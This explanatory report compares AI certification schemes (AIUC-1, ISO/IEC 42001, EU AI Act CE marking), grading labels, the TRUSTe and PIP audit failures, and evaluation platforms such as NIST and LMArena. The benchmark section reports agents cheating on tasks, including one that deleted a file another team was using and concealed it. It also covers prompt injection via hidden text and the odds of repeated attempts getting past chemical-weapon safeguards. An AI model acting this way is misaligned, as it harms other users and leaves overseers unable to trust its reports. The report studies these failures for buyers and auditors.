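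In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser (2026) found weak points in the scheme's design. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. Documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. The certificate reflects only the yearly audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results.

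The bigger difference from ISO/IEC 42001 is that AIUC accredits the auditors itself, while also writing the standard, running the tests, issuing the certificates and selling insurance to companies that hold them. Its founders argue that selling insurance keeps AIUC honest, because it would have to pay if a certified agent did damage. The argument is partly convincing, but it applies only to losses that AIUC insures. An applicant rejected by a certified agent, for example, is unlikely to make a claim if they never learn why. AIUC also helps companies close gaps, which an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not do, because the general rules for such certifiers forbid them to consult on management systems.

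In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering a combined assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's existing framework, in which a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). For the ranking tool, SOC 2 would cover who at the vendor can open applicants' files, and AIUC-1 would cover whether the hidden line in the CV works. The AICPA also opened a consultation on new SOC 2 criteria that month (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

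AIUC-1 adoption is at an early stage, and new holders are still the first of their kind to be certified. Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, announced its certificate in May 2026 and called itself the first platform in its category to get one, according to Bramwell's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). KPMG was the first Big Four accounting firm to be certified. In November BlackLine became the first certified "agentic financial operations platform", according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Vendors can add the certificate to their entries in STAR, a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, where buyers can look it up.

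| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Malta's certificate, as of 2021 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Two non-profit standards bodies | A state authority | A private company |
| Main evidence | Documents and meetings about management procedures | Code compared with the maker's blueprint, plus records of operation | Technical tests of a chosen agent, plus a review of controls |
| Who approves the auditors | National accreditation bodies | The authority | AIUC |
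| Full audit | Every three years | Every two years | Every year |
| Checks in between | Yearly surveillance audit | New audit after a material change | Technical tests every quarter |
| Known take-up | Holders include KPMG and Fieldguide | Compulsory audits of cryptocurrency businesses and a Covid-19 app | Holders include KPMG, Fieldguide and BlackLine |

### CE marking under the EU's AI Act

These schemes are voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires them. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to carry the CE marking already found on toys and electrical goods. By using this marking, a maker declares that its product meets EU law.

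Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), the vendor of a hiring tool will assess its own product before adding the CE marking, though most people would assume that an outside body had inspected it. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI under eight headings, and hiring is one of them. Under Article 43, providers of systems under seven of the headings, including hiring, follow "internal control", which involves no outside body. The vendor would prepare technical documentation, check it against the Act's requirements, and confirm that its quality-management system complies and that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the tool in an EU database. In ISO/IEC terminology this is a first-party declaration, so the CE marking on a hiring tool will not be a certification label. National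 authorities can investigate afterwards.

The eighth heading is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people by their faces at a distance. Providers of these systems may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to match the Act, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise they need a **notified body**, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated.

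| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, welfare and other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The provider if it fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | As above, but a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body | 2 December 2027 |
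| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the same amendments, a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. It may assess the product itself if the product's own law allows this for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards, and if it also follows standards covering all the AI requirements. Assessors already approved under product laws can examine the AI as well if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Machinery has moved out of this system,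 and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

The amendments also clarify an exemption for older systems. If the vendor lawfully sells its ranking tool in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. For some time after that date, applicants may therefore encounter legal hiring tools both with and without the CE marking.

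A shortage of standards is still holding up certification. The Commission requested standards in 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management for AI providers, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). These standards matter because the law presumes that a system complies with the Act if its provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. If the other standards are late again and the Commission issues no substitute, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body.

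The Act lets a notified body go well beyond reviewing documents. It can inspect the training data, demand further tests and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters. No voluntary scheme described here offers such legally backed white-box access. The certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for AI in a regulated product, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act reserves this in-depth audit for a small share of high-risk systems.

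CE marking applies to high-risk systems built with general-purpose models, but not to the models themselves. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models and pointed developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of compliance.

### Pass marks and grades

ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and CE marking all work as pass-or-fail labels. This suits a legal minimum, since a product either may be sold or may not, but it is less helpful to a retailer choosing between two tools. If the threshold is an impact ratio of 0.8, tools at 0.81 and 0.99 get the same label, and the vendor of the first can't earn a better one by improving the tool. Letter grades show the difference, but someone has to decide how to combine different qualities into one grade.

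*AI Auditing* (2024) proposes an "algo-score", a letter grade for AI systems. Galdon Clavell wrote the paper for the expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, but the proposal is not the Board's official position. She considers the Nutri-Score on food and the EU's energy label on appliances as models.

Nutri-Score gives a food up to 10 points for each thing people should eat less of, such as sugar or salt, and up to 5 for each beneficial ingredient, such as fibre. It subtracts the good points from the bad ones. The result, from −15 (best) to +40 (worst), determines a letter grade from A to E. A manufacturer can therefore improve a sugary cereal's grade by adding fibre. Galdon Clavell rejects this method for AI because good practice could make up for bad.

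To illustrate her concern, suppose a label scores two ranking tools from 0 to 100 on each of five criteria and takes a weighted average. A tool needs an average of 80 for an A and 70 for a B.

| Criterion | Weight | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance records | 30% | 95 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 90 | 75 |
| Security | 20% | 90 | 75 |
| Monitoring after sale | 20% | 95 | 75 |
| Equal treatment of women and men | 10% | 20 | 75 |
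| **Weighted total** | **100%** | **85.5** | **75** |

Tool 1 gets an A and Tool 2 a B, even though Tool 1 treats women very badly. Tool 1's total is 28.5 + 18 + 18 + 19 + 2 = 85.5, and if it had scored zero for equal treatment, it would still have 83.5 points and an A. A criterion with weight *w* can lower a tool's total by at most 100 × *w* points, which is 10 points for equal treatment. A tool that is perfect in every other respect can therefore score zero on any one criterion with a weight of 20% or less and keep its A. Giving equal treatment a larger weight would help, but the other weights would have to shrink, and a failure in security would then lower the total less.

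The alternative is to set minimum requirements. Galdon Clavell describes an earlier AI ethics label, proposed in 2019 by a group at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It gives separate grades from A to G for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability, and a system must meet every minimum requirement for a grade to receive it. If the lowest score in the example decided the grade, Tool 1 would drop to the bottom of the scale and Tool 2 would keep its B. But with minimums, a vendor with one bad score can't raise its grade by improving anything else. The best compromise is probably to set minimums where failure would do serious harm and average the other scores. The Bertelsmann label had seen little adoption by 2024, which Galdon Clavell attributes partly to weak incentives and its distance from legal requirements.

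Her own proposal borrows from the energy label. It would look at three areas:

- governance, such as having a responsible officer, risk assessments and compliance with standards like ISO/IEC 42001
- the model's fairness and performance, including model cards, measurements and adversarial tests
- what happens after release, including regular bias audits, incident reports and ways for people to seek redress

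A developer would earn a better letter grade by completing specified tasks in these areas. It could also earn up to three plus signs on any letter for extra effort, such as having an independent auditor verify the information or opening its data to researchers.

A fridge's energy label is based on its measured electricity use, but AI has no comparable unit of measurement. Galdon Clavell therefore proposes scoring developers on whether they have carried out the required exercises and can document them. The ranking tool's vendor could then earn credit for running a bias test that its tool failed. Independent verification would be optional, so a plain A could rest entirely on the vendor's own paperwork. The proposal is a sketch that leaves out how the three areas would combine into one letter, so a serious failure in one area might not show in the overall grade.

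Plus signs also worked poorly on the EU's energy label. The EU added grades up to A+++ in 2010, as appliances became too efficient for the old scale. So many models then reached the top grades that in 2021 the EU began returning to a plain scale from A to G.

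## Do certification labels tell buyers and users the truth?

Buyers often can't tell how good an AI system is before they pay for it, and this hurts careful vendors as well as buyers. Suppose a sound ranking tool is worth $100,000 a year to a retailer and an unsound one $40,000. If half the tools on sale are sound and the retailer can't tell which, it should pay no more than the average, $70,000, for any of them. A careful vendor that needs $80,000 a year to cover its testing and support can't sell at that price, so it cuts the testing or leaves the market. The average tool then gets worse, and the price falls further. The economist George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970, using the market for used cars.

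A reliable label would let the careful vendor charge more than $70,000, because the retailer would know what it was getting. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper from the Digital Trust Council, argues that firms that invest seriously in AI safety and fairness can't consistently prove it to consumers, regulators and shareholders, and proposes independent certification as the remedy. The argument holds only if labelled tools are better than the rest.

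### How much a label proves

A label's reliability depends on how accurate the audit is and on what share of the submitted tools are sound. Suppose 1,000 vendors each submit one tool, and 700 of the tools are sound. The audit passes 95% of the sound tools (665) and 30% of the unsound ones (90), so 88% of the 755 labelled tools are sound. If only 500 of the submitted tools are sound, the same audit passes 475 sound tools and 150 unsound ones, and 76% of the labelled tools are sound.

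This is the share of labelled tools that are sound, for a lax audit and a stricter one:

| Share of applicants with sound tools | Audit passes 30% of unsound tools | Audit passes 10% of unsound tools |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% | 88% | 96% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 70% |

Strictness matters most when many applicants are unsound. Passing more of the sound tools helps very little. If the lax audit passed all of them instead of 95%, the 76% would rise only to 77%.

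A tool with a label can even be less likely to be sound than one without. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 tools on the market are sound, and the vendors of 100 sound tools and 100 unsound ones apply for a label. If 95 of the sound tools and 30 of the unsound ones pass the lax audit, 76% of labelled tools are sound. Among the 875 tools without a label, 705 (81%) are sound. A buyer would do slightly better to pick an unlabelled tool, even though the auditors rejected most of the unsound tools they checked.

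This happens because the vendors of unsound tools were four times as likely to apply, while sound tools were only about three times as likely to pass. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) shows more generally that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy firms are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy firms. Vendors of poor tools may well be the most eager to apply, because an unknown vendor with a poor tool can gain much more from a label than a well-known vendor with satisfied customers. A strict audit counteracts this, since a vendor that expects to fail has less reason to pay for one.

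### Do people trust labelled AI more?

A label can help or mislead only if people respond to it. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. They used the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated both again as if the AI had earned it. The average ratings all rose:

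| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high-stakes use | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high-stakes use | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low-stakes use | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low-stakes use | 72 | 76 |

The label made more difference when the stakes were high. It raised willingness to use the AI from 36 to 64 for hiring, and from 75 to 80 for price comparison. When asked where they would prefer a label, 63% of participants chose their high-stakes use and 22% chose their low-stakes use.

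Only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. Interviewees thought it dealt well with privacy and data protection but lacked a measure of the AI's accuracy, and some feared that a label without one could encourage "blind trust". Interviewees also understood the criteria differently from the people who wrote them. Eleven of the 12 said the security criterion covered what they had expected, but only two said so of "fair user interaction", the criterion closest to what a job applicant would care about.

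The survey may overstate the label's effect. The same people answered the same questions before and after reading about the label, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. None of them used a real system. The foundation behind the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey, although Scharowski and colleagues report that independent researchers did all the design and analysis.

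Newer experiments remove some of these doubts. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants, in which only some people saw a label. The first two involved an invented hiring tool called MyJob, and the third added university admissions and recommendations for music and television series. In the third, the label raised trust by roughly one point on a seven-point scale. The stakes made no significant difference, contrary to the Swiss result. People who saw a labelled system also trusted a second, unlabelled one less, so a sound vendor that hasn't applied for a popular label could lose sales.

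De Almeida and colleagues also found that people trusted an AI tool more when its label listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI than when the label was plain. The longer label gave no test results, so it raised trust without telling people how well the tool worked.

Other studies found weaker effects. *In seal we trust* (2024), by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, reports that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system unless people trusted the institution that issued the seal. That fits the Swiss survey, in which 86% wanted a government or a non-governmental organisation to award the label and only 5% wanted a company to do so. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites two earlier studies that found no effect. It also describes a proposed "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness above which labels no longer raise trust in a system. If that is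 right, a lax label would raise trust in poor systems more than in good ones.

People may also believe a label without acting on it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them, and some saw a warning that it was sycophantic. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed people. The study tested warnings rather than certificates, but its results suggest that even a label that accurately discloses a flaw may not protect users much.

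Bad experiences might eventually correct misplaced trust. The company OwnYourAI, summarising another experiment, reports that people lost more trust in an unreliable AI system if it was certified than if it was not. But users have to notice the failure, and a recruiter may never find out about the good applicants that a certified tool ranked too low.

### The websites that TRUSTe certified

Most of these experiments measured whether people believe labels. To find out whether labels deserve to be believed, researchers need to compare certified products with uncertified ones, as Edelman did for websites. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of online privacy at the time, awarded seals that sites displayed on registration and checkout pages. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's software gave a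 different email address to every form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

Of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites in the sample, 5.4% failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. Giving an email address to Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, led to 485 emails a week.

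TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Those changes may have improved some sites, but the failure rate is weak evidence that the seal identifies trustworthy ones, because a certifier that failed applicants at random could report the same rate.

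A better defence of TRUSTe is that its rules and SiteAdvisor's tests covered different things. The rules concerned privacy policies and did not limit how many emails a site could send, so Maxmoolah could fail the tests and still meet TRUSTe's standard. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. A seal can therefore correctly show that a site meets a standard and still mislead the people who see it. Buyers of AI could likewise mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a general sign of good practice.

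The seal also became less reliable over time. Among all TRUSTe members, including less popular sites, the share that failed the tests rose from zero in 1998, when there were only a few dozen members, to 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman suggests that trustworthy founding members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit because users were slow to notice the change. His data fit this explanation, though he had to judge past members by their later behaviour.

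A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. It evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own conditions. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1%) failed the tests, although the numbers are too small to rule out luck. But BBBOnLine was slow. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

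AI vendors have just as much incentive to borrow a good reputation, but TRUSTe's failure rates do not carry over to AI labels. Schemes that send auditors or run technical tests check far more than TRUSTe did. However, Edelman could test websites from outside, while few outsiders can test a ranking tool that a vendor sells only to employers, so it might take longer to find out if the worst vendors were collecting AI labels.

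### The certified implants filled with the wrong gel

More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). PIP needed a certificate from a notified body to sell them in Europe, and it chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004. It carried out 13 checks at PIP between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, the newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

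From October 2002, PIP filled implants with a silicone gel different from the one in its approved design. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. The unapproved gel could cause inflammation and the implants were at risk of rupturing early, so health authorities advised women to have them removed.

The fraud was visible in the purchasing records. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but did not add fake purchases of the approved gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. The court agreed that this obvious anomaly justified a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud because staff hid the unapproved gel only when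 they knew an audit was coming. Asking the gel's supplier would also have alerted the auditors.

TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures rather than test finished implants, that PIP systematically hid the evidence, and that the criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud. EU law partly supports this defence. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read business records, but had to act once there was evidence that a device might not comply.

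An AI vendor could deceive a certifier similarly, through model substitution, and could switch the models back before a visit far faster than PIP could move barrels of gel. Auditors could look for the same kind of mismatch that TÜV missed. For example, if the ranking tool's vendor claims to have retrained its model on a large new dataset, it should have an invoice for the data and a record of the computing time. The PIP case doesn't show how common such fraud is, because it involved one company whose managers deliberately deceived TÜV. Many faults in AI systems are honest mistakes, which a vendor has less reason to hide.

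### Surprise inspections, registers, expiry and liability

**Surprise inspections** address the weakness that PIP exploited, and a certifier can deter cheating without inspecting every vendor. Suppose a vendor would save $200,000 a year by skipping its bias work and lose $1 million in sales if the certifier found out. The vendor would expect to lose money by cheating if the yearly chance of detection were above 20%. If an inspection uncovers cheating 80% of the time, the certifier needs to inspect just over one vendor in four each year. For AI, it could do some inspections cheaply by posing as a customer and sending test applications to the live tool. Inspectors still need to be competent, though. TÜV's auditors could have spotted the missing gel purchases even on a visit that PIP knew about.

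**Public registers** of refusals and withdrawals would show whether an unlabelled product had failed an audit or never had one. Scharowski and colleagues point out that people can't tell this from a missing label. Registers would also discourage vendors from trying one certifier after another. In the earlier example, an unsound tool had a 30% chance of passing. If its vendor tried three certifiers that made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If every vendor did this and half of them had sound tools, the share of labelled tools that were sound would fall from 76% to 60%.

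A registry that vendors fill in themselves, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR, is unlikely to list refusals. Publishing refusals would deter some vendors of sound tools from applying, because they would fear being refused by mistake. A register of refusals could reduce that fear by also showing when a vendor fixed the problem and passed. Edelman would add consumers' complaints, which the US Department of Transportation already publishes for airlines.

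**Expiry when the model changes** would stop vendors from using an old result to sell an updated model. The Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two audits in between. If a vendor updates its model every month and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious, unnoticed fault, the chance that the tool is still free of such faults after three years is 0.98³⁶, or 48%. After three months it is 94%, which is a good argument for quarterly tests. But if every update cancelled the label, vendors would have a reason to delay security fixes. A sensible compromise is to print the model version on the label, rerun automated tests after small updates and, as in Malta's scheme, require a new audit only after large ones.

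**Liability for certifiers** would make wrong certificates expensive for them. Edelman notes that a certifier earns a fee when it approves a bad site and nothing when it refuses one, and that TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. He proposes that certifiers pay for their worst mistakes if they failed to take reasonable care. Liability would also give injured customers someone else to claim from when the manufacturer has no money left. PIP went into liquidation in 2010, so Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV instead.

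The EU judges left the conditions for such claims to national law, and the results differed by country. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, written before the EU ruling, reported that a French court had found TÜV liable but that every German court to consider the question had found it not liable. In February 2021 a French appeal court ordered TÜV to compensate more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but sent the question of compensation to another appeal court, because the appeal judges had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. Two more French rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier can be liable if it should have carried out inspections that could have revealed the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's *Product Liability and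 Safety 2025* (2025).

Liability gives certifiers a reason to inspect more carefully, but they may respond by charging more or refusing to certify unfamiliar kinds of AI. It also works slowly, and would work less well for hiring tools than for implants. A woman with a PIP implant knew what she had received and could show a court the medical harm. A rejected job applicant would first have to learn that a certified tool had ranked her, and then prove that a proper audit would have caught the fault that kept her from getting an interview.

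## How do public platforms evaluate algorithms, and can their scores be trusted?

Public evaluation platforms test different algorithms in the same way, just as the service Edelman used to examine TRUSTe's seal had tested certified and uncertified websites. Some platforms take an algorithm from its developer and run it on data the developer has never seen. Leaderboards send questions to models that are already online and rank the models by their answers. Other projects collect what ordinary users notice or record while using a system.

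### Running algorithms on hidden data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition for more than two decades, and since 2017 it has accepted new algorithms all year round. Developers send it compiled software, which can be run without revealing the source code. NIST runs the software on its own machines, using photographs from visa applications, border crossings and police files, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. Because NIST holds the software, a developer can't swap in a better model halfway through the test. NIST also limits how often each developer may enter, which makes it slow to tune an algorithm to the test by trial and error.

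A face recognition algorithm can make two kinds of error. A false positive mistakes two people for one, and may unlock a phone for a stranger or send the police to the wrong address. A false negative fails to recognise the same person in two photographs. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST measured both in 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. If an airport sets a passport gate to let through one white impostor in 100,000, a hundredfold difference means that it lets through one in 1,000 from the group with the most false positives. False negatives varied much less between groups.

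The same study found that the disparity was avoidable, since some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces. An audit of one vendor could hardly have established this. Among algorithms that search a large collection of photographs for a match, the fairest were also among the most accurate. Because of these findings, a vendor with a large gap could no longer tell buyers that all face recognition had the same problem.

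In 2023 NIST split the programme in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation still measures how well algorithms identify people and breaks down their errors by groups such as sex and region of birth. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation covers other tasks, including estimating age from a photograph, a method websites use to keep children out. NIST's 2024 report on age estimation compared six algorithms and found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than men's.

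These NIST results describe the software a developer chose to submit, which may be a prototype rather than the product on sale. They also don't account for the camera, the lighting or the threshold that a police force or an airport sets for declaring a match. Buyers can use the results to shortlist algorithms, but still have to test them where they will be used.

*Audit AI* (Fernandes, 2021), a master's thesis, shows how the method might extend to other algorithms, such as the ranking tool. Fernandes interviewed developers, auditors and researchers, then built a prototype website where developers list their algorithms and auditors upload their own test data and download the answers without seeing any source code. The final design connects to each algorithm over the internet, which is easier for developers than handing over a program but gives up the main protection in NIST's method. Because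 the algorithm stays on the developer's machines, the ranking tool's vendor could connect a fairer version than the one it sells, and could keep a copy of every test application.

France tried early on to create a state-backed platform. After a 2016 law on digital government, the government asked Inria, the national research institute for computer science, to set up TransAlgo to develop methods and software for making algorithms transparent and accountable. TransAlgo held workshops and gathered research and tools, but it appears never to have become a service that tested named algorithms and published the results. As a research project, it could not make companies submit anything. Inria later started Regalia, which develops auditing tools for regulators, who do have that power.

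### How LMArena turns votes into a ranking

Developers of the leading general-purpose models don't hand over their software, so leaderboards have to access the models over the internet. The best-known leaderboard is LMArena, now called Arena. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and then learns the models' names.

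A simple count of wins would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method published in 1952 and also used for sports rankings. Each AI model *i* has a rating *R*ᵢ, and the chance that it beats model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

LMArena chooses the ratings that make its collected votes most likely. Two models with the same rating should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so a reader can't interpret a rating of 1,400 without knowing the other models' ratings.

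With this formula, LMArena can rank models that have never been compared directly. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) lists the assumptions behind this. The votes must be a fair sample of each model's performance. Strength must be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. And every model must be linked to every other through a chain of comparisons, or the ratings in one group can't be compared with those in another.

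The second assumption fails whenever models are good at different things. Suppose model A wins 80% of its contests against B on programming requests but only 40% on essays. If half of the visitors ask about programming and the rest want essays, A wins 60% overall and leads by 70 points. If only a fifth ask about programming, A wins 48% and trails by 14 points, although neither model has changed. In both cases, a company that wants a model for writing essays should ignore the overall ranking and use one for writing.

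An LMArena score measures how often visitors to the site prefer a model's answers to their own questions after briefly comparing two replies. It doesn't directly measure whether the answers are true. Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, and in 2024 LMArena introduced a statistical correction for this. The score also doesn't capture how a model performs over weeks of real work. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rated Claude 3.5 among the best models for his daily work, although LMArena's voters had placed it well down the list. That is one user's judgement, but he also pointed to small models with little knowledge of the world near the top.

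### Testing for harm

Other leaderboards use fixed tests instead of votes. AILuminate, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers. The first full version, released in December 2024, used 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. A group of AI models judged whether each answer broke the benchmark's rules.

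The grades run from Poor to Excellent, and most depend on a comparison with small open models that serve as a reference. A chatbot earns a Good if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, a Very Good if it has fewer than half as many, and a Poor if it has more than three times as many. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, a chatbot at 1.1% and another at 2.9% will both be graded Good, although the second fails nearly three times as often. An Excellent requires fewer than one violation per 1,000 answers, regardless of the reference, and no chatbot earned one in the first results. A relative grade shows a buyer how a product compares with ordinary practice, but if ordinary practice is poor, a product graded Good may still be unsuitable for a service that children use.

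Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, also covers AI agents. It has 17 benchmarks and includes results for 78 models, though not every model takes every test. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

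| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Reporting the scores with decimals makes the differences at the top look more certain than they are. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which includes rates close to the leader's. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large to raise the same doubt.

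Models also rank differently depending on the risk being tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection through hidden text. For a buyer who wants an agent to read strangers' CVs, that ranking matters at least as much as the one for cheating.

Some of the tracker's figures cover only a single attempt, so they understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 95% chance against the second. These estimates are rough because real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a developer may ban the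 account. Gray Swan did find that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is a detailed critique of LMArena, a public ranking of AI models. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that LMArena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 such versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

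If a developer publishes the highest of several scores, that score will on average be too high, because it usually reflects luck as well as merit. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that the two scores have overlapping margins of error, so they are not evidence of a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. The copies were identical, so the 17-point difference had to be noise, and a developer free to hide the lower score would have gained from that noise.

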